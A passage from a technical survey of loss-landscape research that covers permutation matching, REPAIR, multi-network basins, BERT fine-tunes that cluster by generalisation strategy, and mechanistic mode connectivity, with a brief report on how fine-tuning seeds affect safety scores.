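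Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) later reported a less favourable result at the same width in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*. After they applied weight matching to ResNet-20 at 32 times its standard width, the midpoint was still 5.1 ± 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the endpoints. For VGG-11 at 16 times its width, the drop was 7.0 points. Differences in training may explain the gap between the two groups' results. The same paper reports low barriers between very wide networks without any reordering, so it is unclear how much of the zero in the table is due to matching.

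Ainsworth and colleagues list the cases they know of where matching failed: thin networks, networks early in training, VGG networks trained on MNIST, ConvNeXt (an image classifier whose design leaves few possible reorderings), and fully connected MNIST networks trained with too low a learning rate under gradient descent or too high a rate under Adam. Altıntaş and colleagues similarly found that a higher learning rate with Adam raised the barrier between runs with the same starting weights. The first version of the *Git Re-Basin* abstract describes loss landscapes as containing nearly a single basin. The later version adds "often", which is more accurate given these failures.

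Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that width matters because a network needs enough capacity for its data. This would explain why matching succeeds easily on MNIST but leaves a barrier on ImageNet. The failure of VGG on MNIST is hard to explain this way, since a large network has more than enough capacity for easy images. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a simpler case, ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the width m grows, the barrier after matching falls, rises and falls again, and eventually shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√m. At that rate, halving the barrier takes a network four times as wide.

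Thin networks may also have a good order that the algorithms miss. Even the small fully connected network in the table has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orders, and Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network. Sharma and colleagues found cases where the algorithms miss orders that exist. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and matched the endpoints. The resulting order also removed most of the barrier between the two networks at earlier points in training, but weight matching applied directly to the unfinished networks failed until about epoch 80. Similarly, for pruned networks, the order computed from the full networks worked better than one computed from the pruned networks themselves. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that two networks differ. It is somewhat stronger evidence when the networks are fully trained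 and unpruned, like the diverged copies that Kwok and colleagues could not match.

There are also pairs for which no order works. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed one by hand. The task is to label a point positive if its first coordinate x₁ is below 0 and its second coordinate x₂ is above 0, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Networks A and B each have two hidden layers of two neurons. Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and B does the reverse. Working through the weights shows that on these inputs both compute

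−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂),

which is zero when the label is positive and negative otherwise. With two neurons in each layer there are four possible orders. For two of them, the network at the midpoint labels every point negative. For the other two, it labels a point positive whenever x₁ is less than x₂. Either way it gets a quarter of the points wrong, so the barrier is at least 25 percentage points of error.

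A and B give identical outputs and base them on the same features of the input, yet no reordering connects them, because reordering cannot move a feature from one layer to another. So even a barrier that remains after the best possible matching doesn't prove that two networks learned different things. A and B are tiny networks with weights that didn't come from training, so they don't contradict the conjecture. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that gradient descent must favour solutions that reordering can connect, and say that the reason is unknown. They also name other changes that preserve a network's function, such as rescaling a layer. Transformers have further symmetries.

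Two of the positive results are also reasons not to treat a low barrier as proof of a shared endpoint. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) found in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* that reordering neurons by weight matching doesn't significantly reduce the distance between two networks, although the method aims to reduce it. The flat line between matched networks therefore cannot be explained by matching revealing two near-copies of one network. Ainsworth and colleagues tested networks trained on different data, dividing CIFAR-100 so that one network saw 80 per cent of the images from half of the classes and 20 per cent from the other half, and a second network saw the rest. After matching, the line between the two had no barrier, and some of the networks on it had a lower test loss across all hundred classes than either endpoint, though not a higher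 accuracy.

### Variance collapse and REPAIR

Matching worked poorly for standard deep residual networks. Before *Git Re-Basin*, the best accuracy at the midpoint between two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 was 77 per cent, while the networks themselves were above 93 per cent. Jordan and colleagues, including all four researchers who proposed the conjecture, traced the problem to the averaging step.

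Consider a neuron in the first hidden layer, and let X₁ and X₂ be its weighted sums in the two matched networks. These sums vary from image to image. In the network at the midpoint, the neuron's sum is exactly (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance v and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(v + v + 2ρv)/4 = v(1 + ρ)/2.

If two matched neurons each have variance v and their correlation is ρ, their average has variance v(1 + ρ)/2, which equals v only when ρ is 1. Jordan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 for typical matched neurons, so averaging removes 30 per cent of the variance. If every layer lost the same share, only about 3 per cent would remain after ten layers. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but in the last layers of averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the measured variance was less than a tenth of its value in the endpoints.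 Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse. It is a problem because a neuron that gives almost the same output for every image is no use for telling images apart.

If independent runs learned the same neurons in a different order, matched neurons would have a correlation near 1. In these networks the correlation is 0.4 even after the best assignment, so the matched neurons are only loosely similar.

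REPAIR corrects the averaged network by rescaling and shifting each neuron's sum so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two endpoint networks. In the first-layer example, the scaling factor at the midpoint is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, REPAIR runs about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network to measure the correction each neuron needs. It doesn't train any weights. The table gives the accuracy of matched networks at the midpoint.

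| Network | Images | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, width multiplier 8, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, width multiplier 8, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, double width | ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% |

After REPAIR, the barrier for ResNet-18 is only about 1.5 percentage points. On ImageNet, it is still 20.1 points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 for the double-width version, so these networks remain far from linearly connected. For VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before REPAIR but was small and roughly the same at every depth afterward.

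The ResNet-20 rows show why *Git Re-Basin* succeeded where earlier work had failed. Residual networks normally use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron by a mean and variance stored during training. Ainsworth and colleagues instead used layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations afresh for each image. This probably stops the loss of variance from building up through the layers, but it makes the endpoints slightly worse. At standard width, ResNet-20 reached 92.4 per cent accuracy with layer normalisation and 93.6 per cent with batch normalisation.

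It is debatable whether a repaired network still counts as a point on the line. There is a good case for part of the correction when the network uses batch normalisation. The stored means and variances depend on the weights, so averaging those of two networks doesn't give the right values for the averaged network. Measuring them again fixes this without changing the trained weights. For ResNet-50, an equivalent correction raised the accuracy at the midpoint to 53.2 per cent, accounting for most of the total gain. The later version of *Git Re-Basin* also remeasures these statistics for its ImageNet result, at the suggestion of Jordan and colleagues.

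The rest of REPAIR goes further by adding scaling factors that neither endpoint has. Multiplying these into the weights gives a network that is no longer the average of the two endpoints. The endpoints themselves need no correction, so the repaired networks form a curve between them. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strict linear interpolation, and say that some such correction seems necessary at practical widths unless the network uses layer normalisation. Such a curve is better evidence of similarity than the 2018 curves, since nobody trained the networks along it, but it still doesn't meet the conjecture's condition, which concerns the barrier on the straight line.

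### More than two networks

Nearly all of these experiments compare two networks at a time, but a single basin would have to hold many runs together. Sharma and colleagues separate two claims that earlier papers had not distinguished. Under weak connectivity, any two networks can be connected by reordering neurons, but network B may need one order to match A and another to match C. Under strong connectivity, each network can be given a single order such that all the reordered networks connect to one another. Only strong connectivity would justify saying that a recipe has a single basin, and Sharma and colleagues argue that the earlier evidence supported only the weak claim.

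The formal conjecture is even stricter than strong connectivity. It reorders only θ₁, by a rule that does not depend on θ₂, so the reordered θ₁ must connect to every network in F without reordering that network, including the original θ₁. The two-neuron networks A and B, which differ only by a swap, satisfy strong connectivity because swapping B's neurons turns it into A. But they fail the formal condition, because A has only two possible orders, A itself and B, and neither connects to both networks. Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for the formal version, and think that weak and strong connectivity are closer to what Entezari and colleagues meant.

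To test for strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. Under strong connectivity we would expect a low barrier, because the order that suits C would also make A and B suit each other. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the barrier fell as the networks grew wider, but it stayed much higher than when A and B were matched directly, so matching to C did not put them in the same basin. Sharma and colleagues conjecture that strong connectivity holds for networks that are wide enough, and suggest that the matching algorithms may be failing to find the right orders. They may be right, but the main evidence so far is the trend with width.

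They had more success applying one neuron order to related networks. For VGG-16, the error barrier between independent endpoints was around 70 percentage points, and the neuron order computed at the end of training reduced it to between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. They call this "essentially" connected, a looser standard than the 2 points that Frankle and colleagues allowed. They also copied each network partway through training and finished training the copies with the data in new orders. When the copies were made at about the fifth epoch or later, copies of the same network shared a basin, and the neuron order computed for the original pair also worked for their copies. One reordering can therefore line up two whole basins, which suggests that the neuron order depends mainly on the early part of training.

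Ainsworth and colleagues tried merging many networks at once, using an algorithm that matches each network in turn to the others and repeats until nothing changes. They merged five fully connected MNIST networks, whose test losses averaged 0.129, into one with a test loss of 0.073. Its test accuracy was 98.3 per cent, compared with 98.5 to 98.7 per cent for the five, and its training loss rose from zero to 0.014. The result is encouraging, but the networks were small, the dataset was an easy one, and they tested only the average of all five. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) similarly observe in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries* that *Git Re-Basin* verified connectivity for two models but covered larger sets only briefly. They examine how search methods designed for two models perform on larger sets.

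Low loss on every line between the networks would also not prove that they share a single convex basin. Three networks form a triangle in weight space, and the loss could be low along all three sides but high in the middle. Sharma and colleagues point out that even strong connectivity falls short of convexity, which requires low loss everywhere between the networks. Showing that the basin is convex therefore requires testing the interior as well as the sides.

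*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) calls the evidence for convexity mixed. It cites, for example, a matching method that left a low but non-zero barrier between networks with only two layers on CIFAR-10. The paper instead proposes that solutions form a star domain, a set with a central point that can be joined to every other point by a straight line within the set. Two runs could still have a barrier between them if neither is at the centre.

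## Fine-tuned language models that generalise by different rules

Nearly all the evidence that independent runs share a basin, once their neurons are reordered to match, comes from image classifiers. The best evidence against this comes from language models fine-tuned to classify text. Runs that start from the same pretrained model and use the same fine-tuning recipe can end in different basins, and a model's basin gives some indication of how it will classify unfamiliar sentences.

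### One hundred fine-tunes of one BERT model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

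The 100 models labelled new MNLI examples very similarly. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In one pair, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", both sentences contain the same words, so a model that relies on word overlap wrongly predicts that the first implies the second. HANS has two labels, implied or not implied, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the models' accuracy on MNLI and on HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails.

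| Test | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, all word-overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Sentences with prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, every model scored at least 93 per cent. The shortcut therefore influenced all of them, but to very different degrees. The models varied much less on HANS's other kinds of shortcut, where nearly all of them did badly.

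McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many minima that attract the models equally, so that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. They had no measurements of the loss surface to support this.

### Turning barriers into clusters

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) made those measurements on the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They first took the five best and five worst models on the word-overlap pairs. Straight lines between models in the same group had little or no barrier in MNLI loss, but lines between models in different groups tended to have a large barrier.

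Neuron order is an unlikely explanation. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each of BERT's attention heads, the best match they found left every neuron in place. They concede that the methods may have missed a better order.

To compare all the models, they needed a definition of a basin that tolerates small bumps. They call a convex set of weights an ε-convex basin if, for any points w₁, …, wₙ in it and any non-negative coefficients α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1,

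L(Σ αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + Σ αₖL(wₖ).

By this definition, the loss of any weighted average of two or more networks in the basin exceeds the weighted average of their losses by at most ε. On planes through three models from the same group, the loss still had a small bump in the middle, but it was lower than the bump on planes through models from both groups.

For the distance between two models, they used the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any part of the line between them:

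CG(a, b) = max over all points p and q on the line from a to b of B(p, q).

The ordinary barrier can miss a bump in the loss when the loss falls first. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The barrier is 0 because the loss never rises above the endpoints. The convexity gap is 0.08 because the loss rises by that much between the second and fourth points. The distinction matters here because averages of two fine-tuned models often had a lower loss than either model.

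The procedure for grouping the models was as follows:

1. Draw a line between two models and measure the MNLI validation loss at every tenth of the way, using 512 examples.
2. Compute the convexity gap from these losses.
3. Repeat this for every pair of the 100 models.
4. Apply spectral clustering, which divides the models so that gaps are small within a group and large between groups.

The procedure did not use HANS, so any relation between the groups and HANS scores is not an artefact of the grouping.

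### What the clusters predict

The MNLI models formed two clusters, of 88 and 12. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 BERT models on QQP, where the task is to recognise duplicate questions, and again found two clusters. They tested these models on PAWS-QQP, which contains questions with their words rearranged. On a third task, CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, only one of 48 models did not cluster with the rest.

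| Training task | Test | Measure | Mean, larger cluster | Mean, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | Accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| MNLI | HANS, word overlap | Accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP | QQP | F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Sentences from the same sources | Correlation with true labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | Sentences from new sources | Correlation with true labels | 0.537 | 0.576 |

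None of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored above about 16 per cent on HANS, while the larger cluster averaged 30 per cent. Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster "generalizing", but its average is still worse than guessing. The CoLA model that was alone in its basin did better on unfamiliar sentences than the other 47, so the less common basin is not always worse.

Cluster membership accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variance in HANS word-overlap scores, as calculated from the cluster sizes, means and spreads. A model's position relative to the centres of the two clusters is more informative. It had an absolute correlation of 0.65 with HANS accuracy when the losses came from only 256 examples, which corresponds to more than 40 per cent of the variance, and the correlation was stronger with 512. Clusters based on the ordinary barrier gave a correlation of only 0.49.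 Juneja and colleagues add that the relation is continuous, with models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behaving somewhat more like those in the smaller one. Describing the models as using two separate strategies therefore overstates the division.

Other HANS pairs help identify the rule each cluster follows. A model that uses sentence structure may wrongly predict that a sentence implies each of its clauses, for example that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on such pairs but worse on the word-overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger cluster use syntax, though often badly.

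The models in the smaller cluster may simply be worse, since the clusters also differ on ordinary validation data. Measured in standard deviations of the larger cluster, this difference is greater than the one on the diagnostic tests. For MNLI, the cluster means are 2.5 standard deviations apart on validation data and 1.9 on HANS. For QQP, they are 7.0 apart on validation data and 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. The results on clauses are good evidence against this explanation for MNLI, because a model that was merely worse should not do better on them. For QQP, Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the clusters. They also note that they measured both the barriers and ordinary performance on the same validation examples, which could make the two look more closely related than they are.

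Sharpness is another possible explanation. If the models that rely on word overlap sat in narrower minima, the loss would rise quickly around them and could create a barrier even between models in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues measured how far very small changes to the weights could raise each model's loss. This measure predicted HANS accuracy poorly, and cluster position predicted it much better. However, plain distance in weight space produced clusters about as clear as those from the convexity gap, so the barrier may not be the property most closely tied to generalisation.

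During fine-tuning on QQP, models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but models well inside either cluster moved closer to its centre, so the division is not just a matter of some runs needing longer to finish. The classifier's random initialisation seems to contribute to the split. When Juneja and colleagues first trained the classifier with BERT's own weights frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole model, the gaps shrank considerably and the clear clusters disappeared. Training the classifier alone is a convex problem, so every run reaches much the same classifier before the other weights start to change. This fits the results of the branching experiments.

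### The difference lies in the later layers

A barrier concerns all the weights at once, so it doesn't show which part of BERT differs. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues looked for the difference by stitching models together in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). They ran a sentence through the early layers of one model and passed the result, unchanged, to the later layers of another. If the two models represent sentences in the same way at that depth, the combined model should still be accurate.

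They ranked the 100 models by their HANS word-overlap scores and compared the ten best with the ten worst, using only MNLI examples. Joining any two of these models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy. Past about 75 per cent of the model's depth, in the last three of this BERT's 12 layers, joining a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two good models or two bad ones still had almost no effect. A statistical comparison of the models' activations also showed the two groups diverging in these layers.

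Fine-tuning started from identical weights, so some agreement in the early layers was expected. The later layers also remained interchangeable within each group, which is more informative. If random variation between runs had simply built up towards the output, two good models would have been incompatible in those layers too. Brown and colleagues infer that all the models build the same useful features and differ only in how the last layers use them. Because they chose models from the extremes of the HANS ranking, the experiment does not show whether the many models in between divide as clearly.

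### Pretraining length as an explanation

One explanation for the split proposed in AI safety is that BERT's pretraining stopped too early. It assumes that linearly connected models use similar mechanisms, which experiments on image classifiers seem to support. BERT fine-tunes split into basins, but fine-tunes of RoBERTa and T5 reportedly stay connected. Both models had more training than BERT, and RoBERTa has the same architecture. Pretraining that continues until the loss has almost stopped falling may leave one set of features clearly more useful than the others, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. If pretraining stopped earlier, several combinations of features would work equally well on the training data, and the one each run adopts would depend on chance.

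Developers usually train large language models on each document only once and stop while the loss is still falling. On this argument they resemble BERT, so fine-tuning them should be path dependent. Smaller models trained on more data, such as LLaMA, should give more consistent results than GPT-3, though not necessarily better ones.

Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI, and these models did much better on HANS than the BERT models. But the barriers between the RoBERTa models were about as large as those between the BERT models, so they are not all linearly connected. RoBERTa's training objective and settings also differ from BERT's, so pretraining length may not be the cause of the different results.

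Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) report the T5 result in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned pairs of T5 models on MNLI and on a reading comprehension task. Performance did not drop significantly on the straight line between the two models in a pair, whether they differed in data order or in random noise added to the starting weights. The exception was adapter tuning, which trains small added modules and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the modules had different starting weights, performance fell sharply along the line.

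Qin and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different seeds and averaged the results. Proponents of the argument have themselves called these experiments weak, mistakenly saying that each used a single pair of models, but three pairs are still very few. In the BERT study, a random pair of MNLI models had about a 21 per cent chance of including one from each cluster. At that rate, three random pairs would all miss the split about half the time, so the T5 results can't rule out a minority basin of similar size.

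Qin and colleagues also report the most direct evidence on pretraining length. They pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch, saved copies along the way and fine-tuned two models on MNLI from each copy. Connectivity improved as pretraining went on, as the argument predicts. But with full fine-tuning, the drop between models had disappeared by 6,250 steps, which took about 5 per cent of the computation used to pretrain BERT. If pretraining length were the explanation, models fine-tuned from fully pretrained BERT should have been connected as well. Either something else about RoBERTa's recipe is responsible, or two models per copy were too few to reveal a split.

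The random seed also mattered for reward models, which predict human ratings of a language model's output. Choosing the best of three to ten seeds improved their performance. However, the claim that the underlying model was far from convergence is a guess.

Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining made some language models less stable in fine-tuning, which is direct evidence against a general rule that longer pretraining improves stability. They also note that MultiBERT was trained on its pretraining data about 100 times over, so BERT-style models poorly represent models that see each document once. Longer pretraining may still improve stability in some settings, as it did for their image classifiers, but it doesn't explain the difference between BERT and the other language models.

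### Tests on newer language models

BERT dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards, so its clusters are better evidence that such a split can happen than of how current models behave. Recent experiments repeat parts of the BERT study on newer models, with mixed results.

Where researchers have measured performance along the straight line between the weights of two seeds, they have mostly found it flat. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test on 18 models, each trained with different seeds to follow simple rules, such as writing in a cipher. At the worst point tested between two seeds, the averaged model kept a median of 98 per cent of what training had gained. This figure measures how well a model follows the rule it was trained on, which is comparable to accuracy on MNLI. It does not show whether the two models would extend the rule in the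 same way to unfamiliar cases.

As with image classifiers, two models can make different decisions even when accuracy barely drops along the line between them. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) describes two fine-tunes of a model that makes classification decisions, with a barrier of only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy between them. They disagreed on 8.3 per cent of decisions. The model at the midpoint disagreed with one on 4.2 per cent and with the other on 4.7 per cent, so behaviour changed gradually along the line. McCoy's BERT models disagreed on 6.9 per cent of MNLI examples on average. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that the overall rate of disagreement is a poor guide to whether two models are in different basins.

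The seed also affects safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tunes for each combination of model and dataset, scored by how readily they complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored between 0.73 and 0.82 depending on the seed. These runs all moved in the same direction, whereas among the BERT models, one run could fail completely on a test that another passed more than half the time.

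Differences in pretraining may matter more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the distances and other geometric relations between cities. The models differed only in their seed, and their final losses were within 5 per cent of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute a new kind of angle, using only groups of cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested the model on groups that mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

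To separate the two sources of chance, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed made much difference only to models near the threshold between failing and succeeding at generalisation. BERT may have been near that threshold on word overlap, which would explain why its fine-tuning seed had such a large effect. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the city task is artificial.

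The difference lay in how the pretrained models represented the cities. Training a poor model to imitate a good model's internal representation raised its accuracy on the mixed groups from near the bottom of the range to about 0.28. Training it to imitate the good model's outputs left it at 0.07, although the two models' predictions became more alike. Yang and Park found that copying representations helped similarly in Pythia, a family of real language models, but only when the representations came from the deep layers. The good and bad BERT models also differed in the later layers.

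Generalisation can even change within a single pretraining run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus on questions where a superficial pattern points to the wrong answer. For example, a prompt gives three sums with answers 1, 2 and 3, then a fourth whose answer is 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4. The largest OLMo3 model's accuracy on this test was 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, and about 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

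These swings carried over to fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive copies on computer code with security flaws, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some copies became more inclined to choose harmful answers, and others became slightly safer. By then, the models had received 9 to 90 times the amount of training that uses computing power most efficiently for their size. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long pretraining settles a model on one set of features. However, the experiment varied the starting point of fine-tuning but not the seed, so it does not show how much fine-tunes of the same copy would differ.

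Repeating the BERT study on a current model would mean fine-tuning it many times, measuring the barriers between the resulting models and testing them on a test like HANS. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even comparisons of a few seeds are rare, because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Its experiments on cognitive biases used three seeds. If 12 per cent of runs ended in a second basin, as they did for BERT on MNLI, an experiment with three seeds would miss that basin about two-thirds of the time.

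## Networks with different mechanisms joined by a low-loss curve

The BERT study measured the barriers between models that happened to differ. A more direct test is to train networks to rely on different features and then examine the loss between them. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) did this with small image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They found that a simple low-loss curve can join two networks with different mechanisms, while the straight line between them has a barrier.

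### Mechanism as a set of invariances

Lubana and colleagues define mechanism by how a network responds to changes in its input:

1. Treat each labelled image as the product of a hidden list of numbers, z₁ to zₘ, one for each attribute, such as the object's shape or the background. Assume that each image corresponds to exactly one list.
2. Intervene on one attribute. Work back from the image to its list, replace zᵢ with a new value α, leave the other numbers alone and generate the image again. This gives a counterfactual image, such as the same cow on a beach.
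3. Compare the network's average loss before and after. The network is invariant to the intervention if L(original images) = average over α of L(images with zᵢ set to α).
4. Repeat this for every attribute. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

The cow classifiers described earlier have different mechanisms by this definition, because randomising the background raises the loss of only the one that relies on the grass.

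The paper also offers a proof that a network invariant to two interventions separately is invariant to both together, which would make it enough to test one attribute at a time. The proof assumes that the network's output also stays the same on images that another intervention has already changed, but step 3 doesn't check this. Suppose a network with two possible labels takes a majority vote of three cues that always agree in the data. Randomising any one cue doesn't change the output, because the other two still form a majority. The network therefore counts as invariant to all three interventions even though it relies entirely on those cues, and it makes mistakes only when at least two of them change at once.

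The definition also leaves out how a network computes its answer. Two networks that give the same output on every possible image share all their invariances, even if they compute that output differently. The two networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand are therefore mechanistically similar by this definition, although they perform the same tests in opposite layers and someone studying their internal circuits would call them different.

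### Images with an artificial cue

Changing only the background of a real photograph is hard, so Lubana and colleagues added attributes they could control. In their version of CIFAR-10, each image with a cue contains a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position identifies the label. In CIFAR-100, the colour of the box encodes the first digit of the class number and its position encodes the second. A third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing from the corresponding Fashion-MNIST class. All these cues are easier to learn than the objects in the photographs, and networks tend to use the simplest feature that predicts the label.

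They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on images with and without cues and tested them on four versions of the test images. The table shows the results expected from a network that relies only on the box and from one that relies only on the photograph.

| Test set | Change to the image | Relies on the box | Relies on the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue kept | None | Accurate | Accurate |
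| Cue removed | No box | Near chance | Accurate |
| Cue randomised | Box in a random position | Near chance | Accurate |
| Image randomised | Box kept, photograph replaced | Accurate | Near chance |

In the last row, the correct label is the one the box indicates. Many of the networks fall between these two extremes, because only some of their training images had a cue. Such a network has to learn something about the photographs, but it can still follow the box when there is one.

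Lubana and colleagues then took one network trained with cues, a, and one trained without, b, and measured accuracy along several paths between them. The curved path was

(1 − t)²a + 2t(1 − t)c + t²b,

where c is a set of weights trained, as in Garipov's method, to keep the loss low along the curve. They trained one such curve on images with cues and another on images without. They also tested the straight line, both before and after reordering neurons by activation matching.

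In both architectures and on all three datasets, loss stayed low along the curves on the kind of images used to train the networks. But accuracy on the other test sets changed along the curves. Moving the box to a random position caused many errors at one end and made no difference at the other. The reliance on the box therefore disappears somewhere along the curve, but the loss on images with a correct cue does not show this change.

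No low-loss straight line joined these networks, even after neuron matching. This result is harder to interpret than the one for curves, because ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on identical data also had a large barrier after matching until Jordan and colleagues applied REPAIR. The barrier alone therefore doesn't show that the cue made the difference.

### Why a low-loss path always exists

The success of the curves is less surprising given Proposition 2, a theoretical result from Lubana and colleagues. If two networks have minimal loss on the same data but different mechanisms, and they have enough spare neurons, some continuous low-loss path joins them.

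The proof relies on earlier work by Şimşek and colleagues, which showed that all the zero-loss solutions form a single connected set if every layer has at least one more neuron than the minimum needed to fit the data with zero error. The theorem requires a smooth activation function in place of ReLU, though smooth functions that meet its conditions can approximate ReLU. The argument does not depend on which features of the data a network uses, so the theorem also covers pairs of networks with different mechanisms.

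The spare neurons matter for the same reason as in the two-neuron example, where a zero-loss path existed only once a third neuron was added. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a related case in which the zero-loss set of a narrow network splits into separate pieces, and different optimisers end in different pieces with a loss barrier between them.

Above that width, a low-loss path is almost no evidence about whether two runs share an endpoint, because a path exists either way. The curves that Yao and colleagues found between independently trained image generators, for example, are compatible with the generators working in the same way or in different ways.

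In the cue experiments, a curve with one trained set of weights in the middle was enough to join networks that relied on different parts of the image. This suggests that even a simple path is not a sign of similarity, which Proposition 2 leaves open because it allows the path to be very complicated.

### The conjecture about straight lines

Straight paths may be more informative than curved ones. Lubana and colleagues conjecture (their Conjecture 1) that two minimisers of the same loss are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture.

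An equivalent statement is that two networks with the same mechanism can always be linearly connected after a suitable reordering of their neurons. This resembles the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues but applies only to networks that share a mechanism, so their conjecture could still fail when two runs learn different mechanisms.

Taken literally, the conjecture is false for reordering alone. The two networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand have the same invariances, but no reordering connects them. Lubana and colleagues mostly restrict their claims to solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds, which excludes this pair. The conjecture is therefore partly about training, like Entezari's.

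In an appendix they analyse a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x).

Suppose networks a and b both fit every training example exactly. On the line between them, each neuron's weighted sum moves steadily from its value in a to its value in b. If both values have the same sign, the neuron's output at each point is the weighted average of its outputs at the two ends, because ReLU either leaves the sum unchanged along the whole line or returns zero along all of it. If the signs differ, the output falls below that average. For example, if the sum is 2 in a and −2 in b, the outputs at the ends are 2 and 0, which average 1, but at the midpoint the sum and output are both 0.

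All the output weights are positive, so no other neuron can make up for the shortfall. The loss therefore stays at zero along the whole line only if the same neurons are active in both networks for every training example. Reordering can help by lining up neurons that are active on the same examples.

The main theorem uses this condition to show that if two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering can make their active neurons agree, so no straight line of zero loss joins them. Complexity here is roughly the number of times the label switches as the attribute's value rises.

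The theorem shows that different mechanisms imply a barrier, which is the converse of Conjecture 1, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues nonetheless say that it verifies the conjecture in the simplified setting. To prove the conjecture, they would have to show that two networks with the same mechanism can always be reordered so that their patterns of active neurons match. They support this step only with experiments on artificial data, using networks with 512 hidden neurons. Networks that relied on the same attribute could be connected, although those using the complex attribute needed reordering first. Networks that relied on attributes of different complexity could not be connected.

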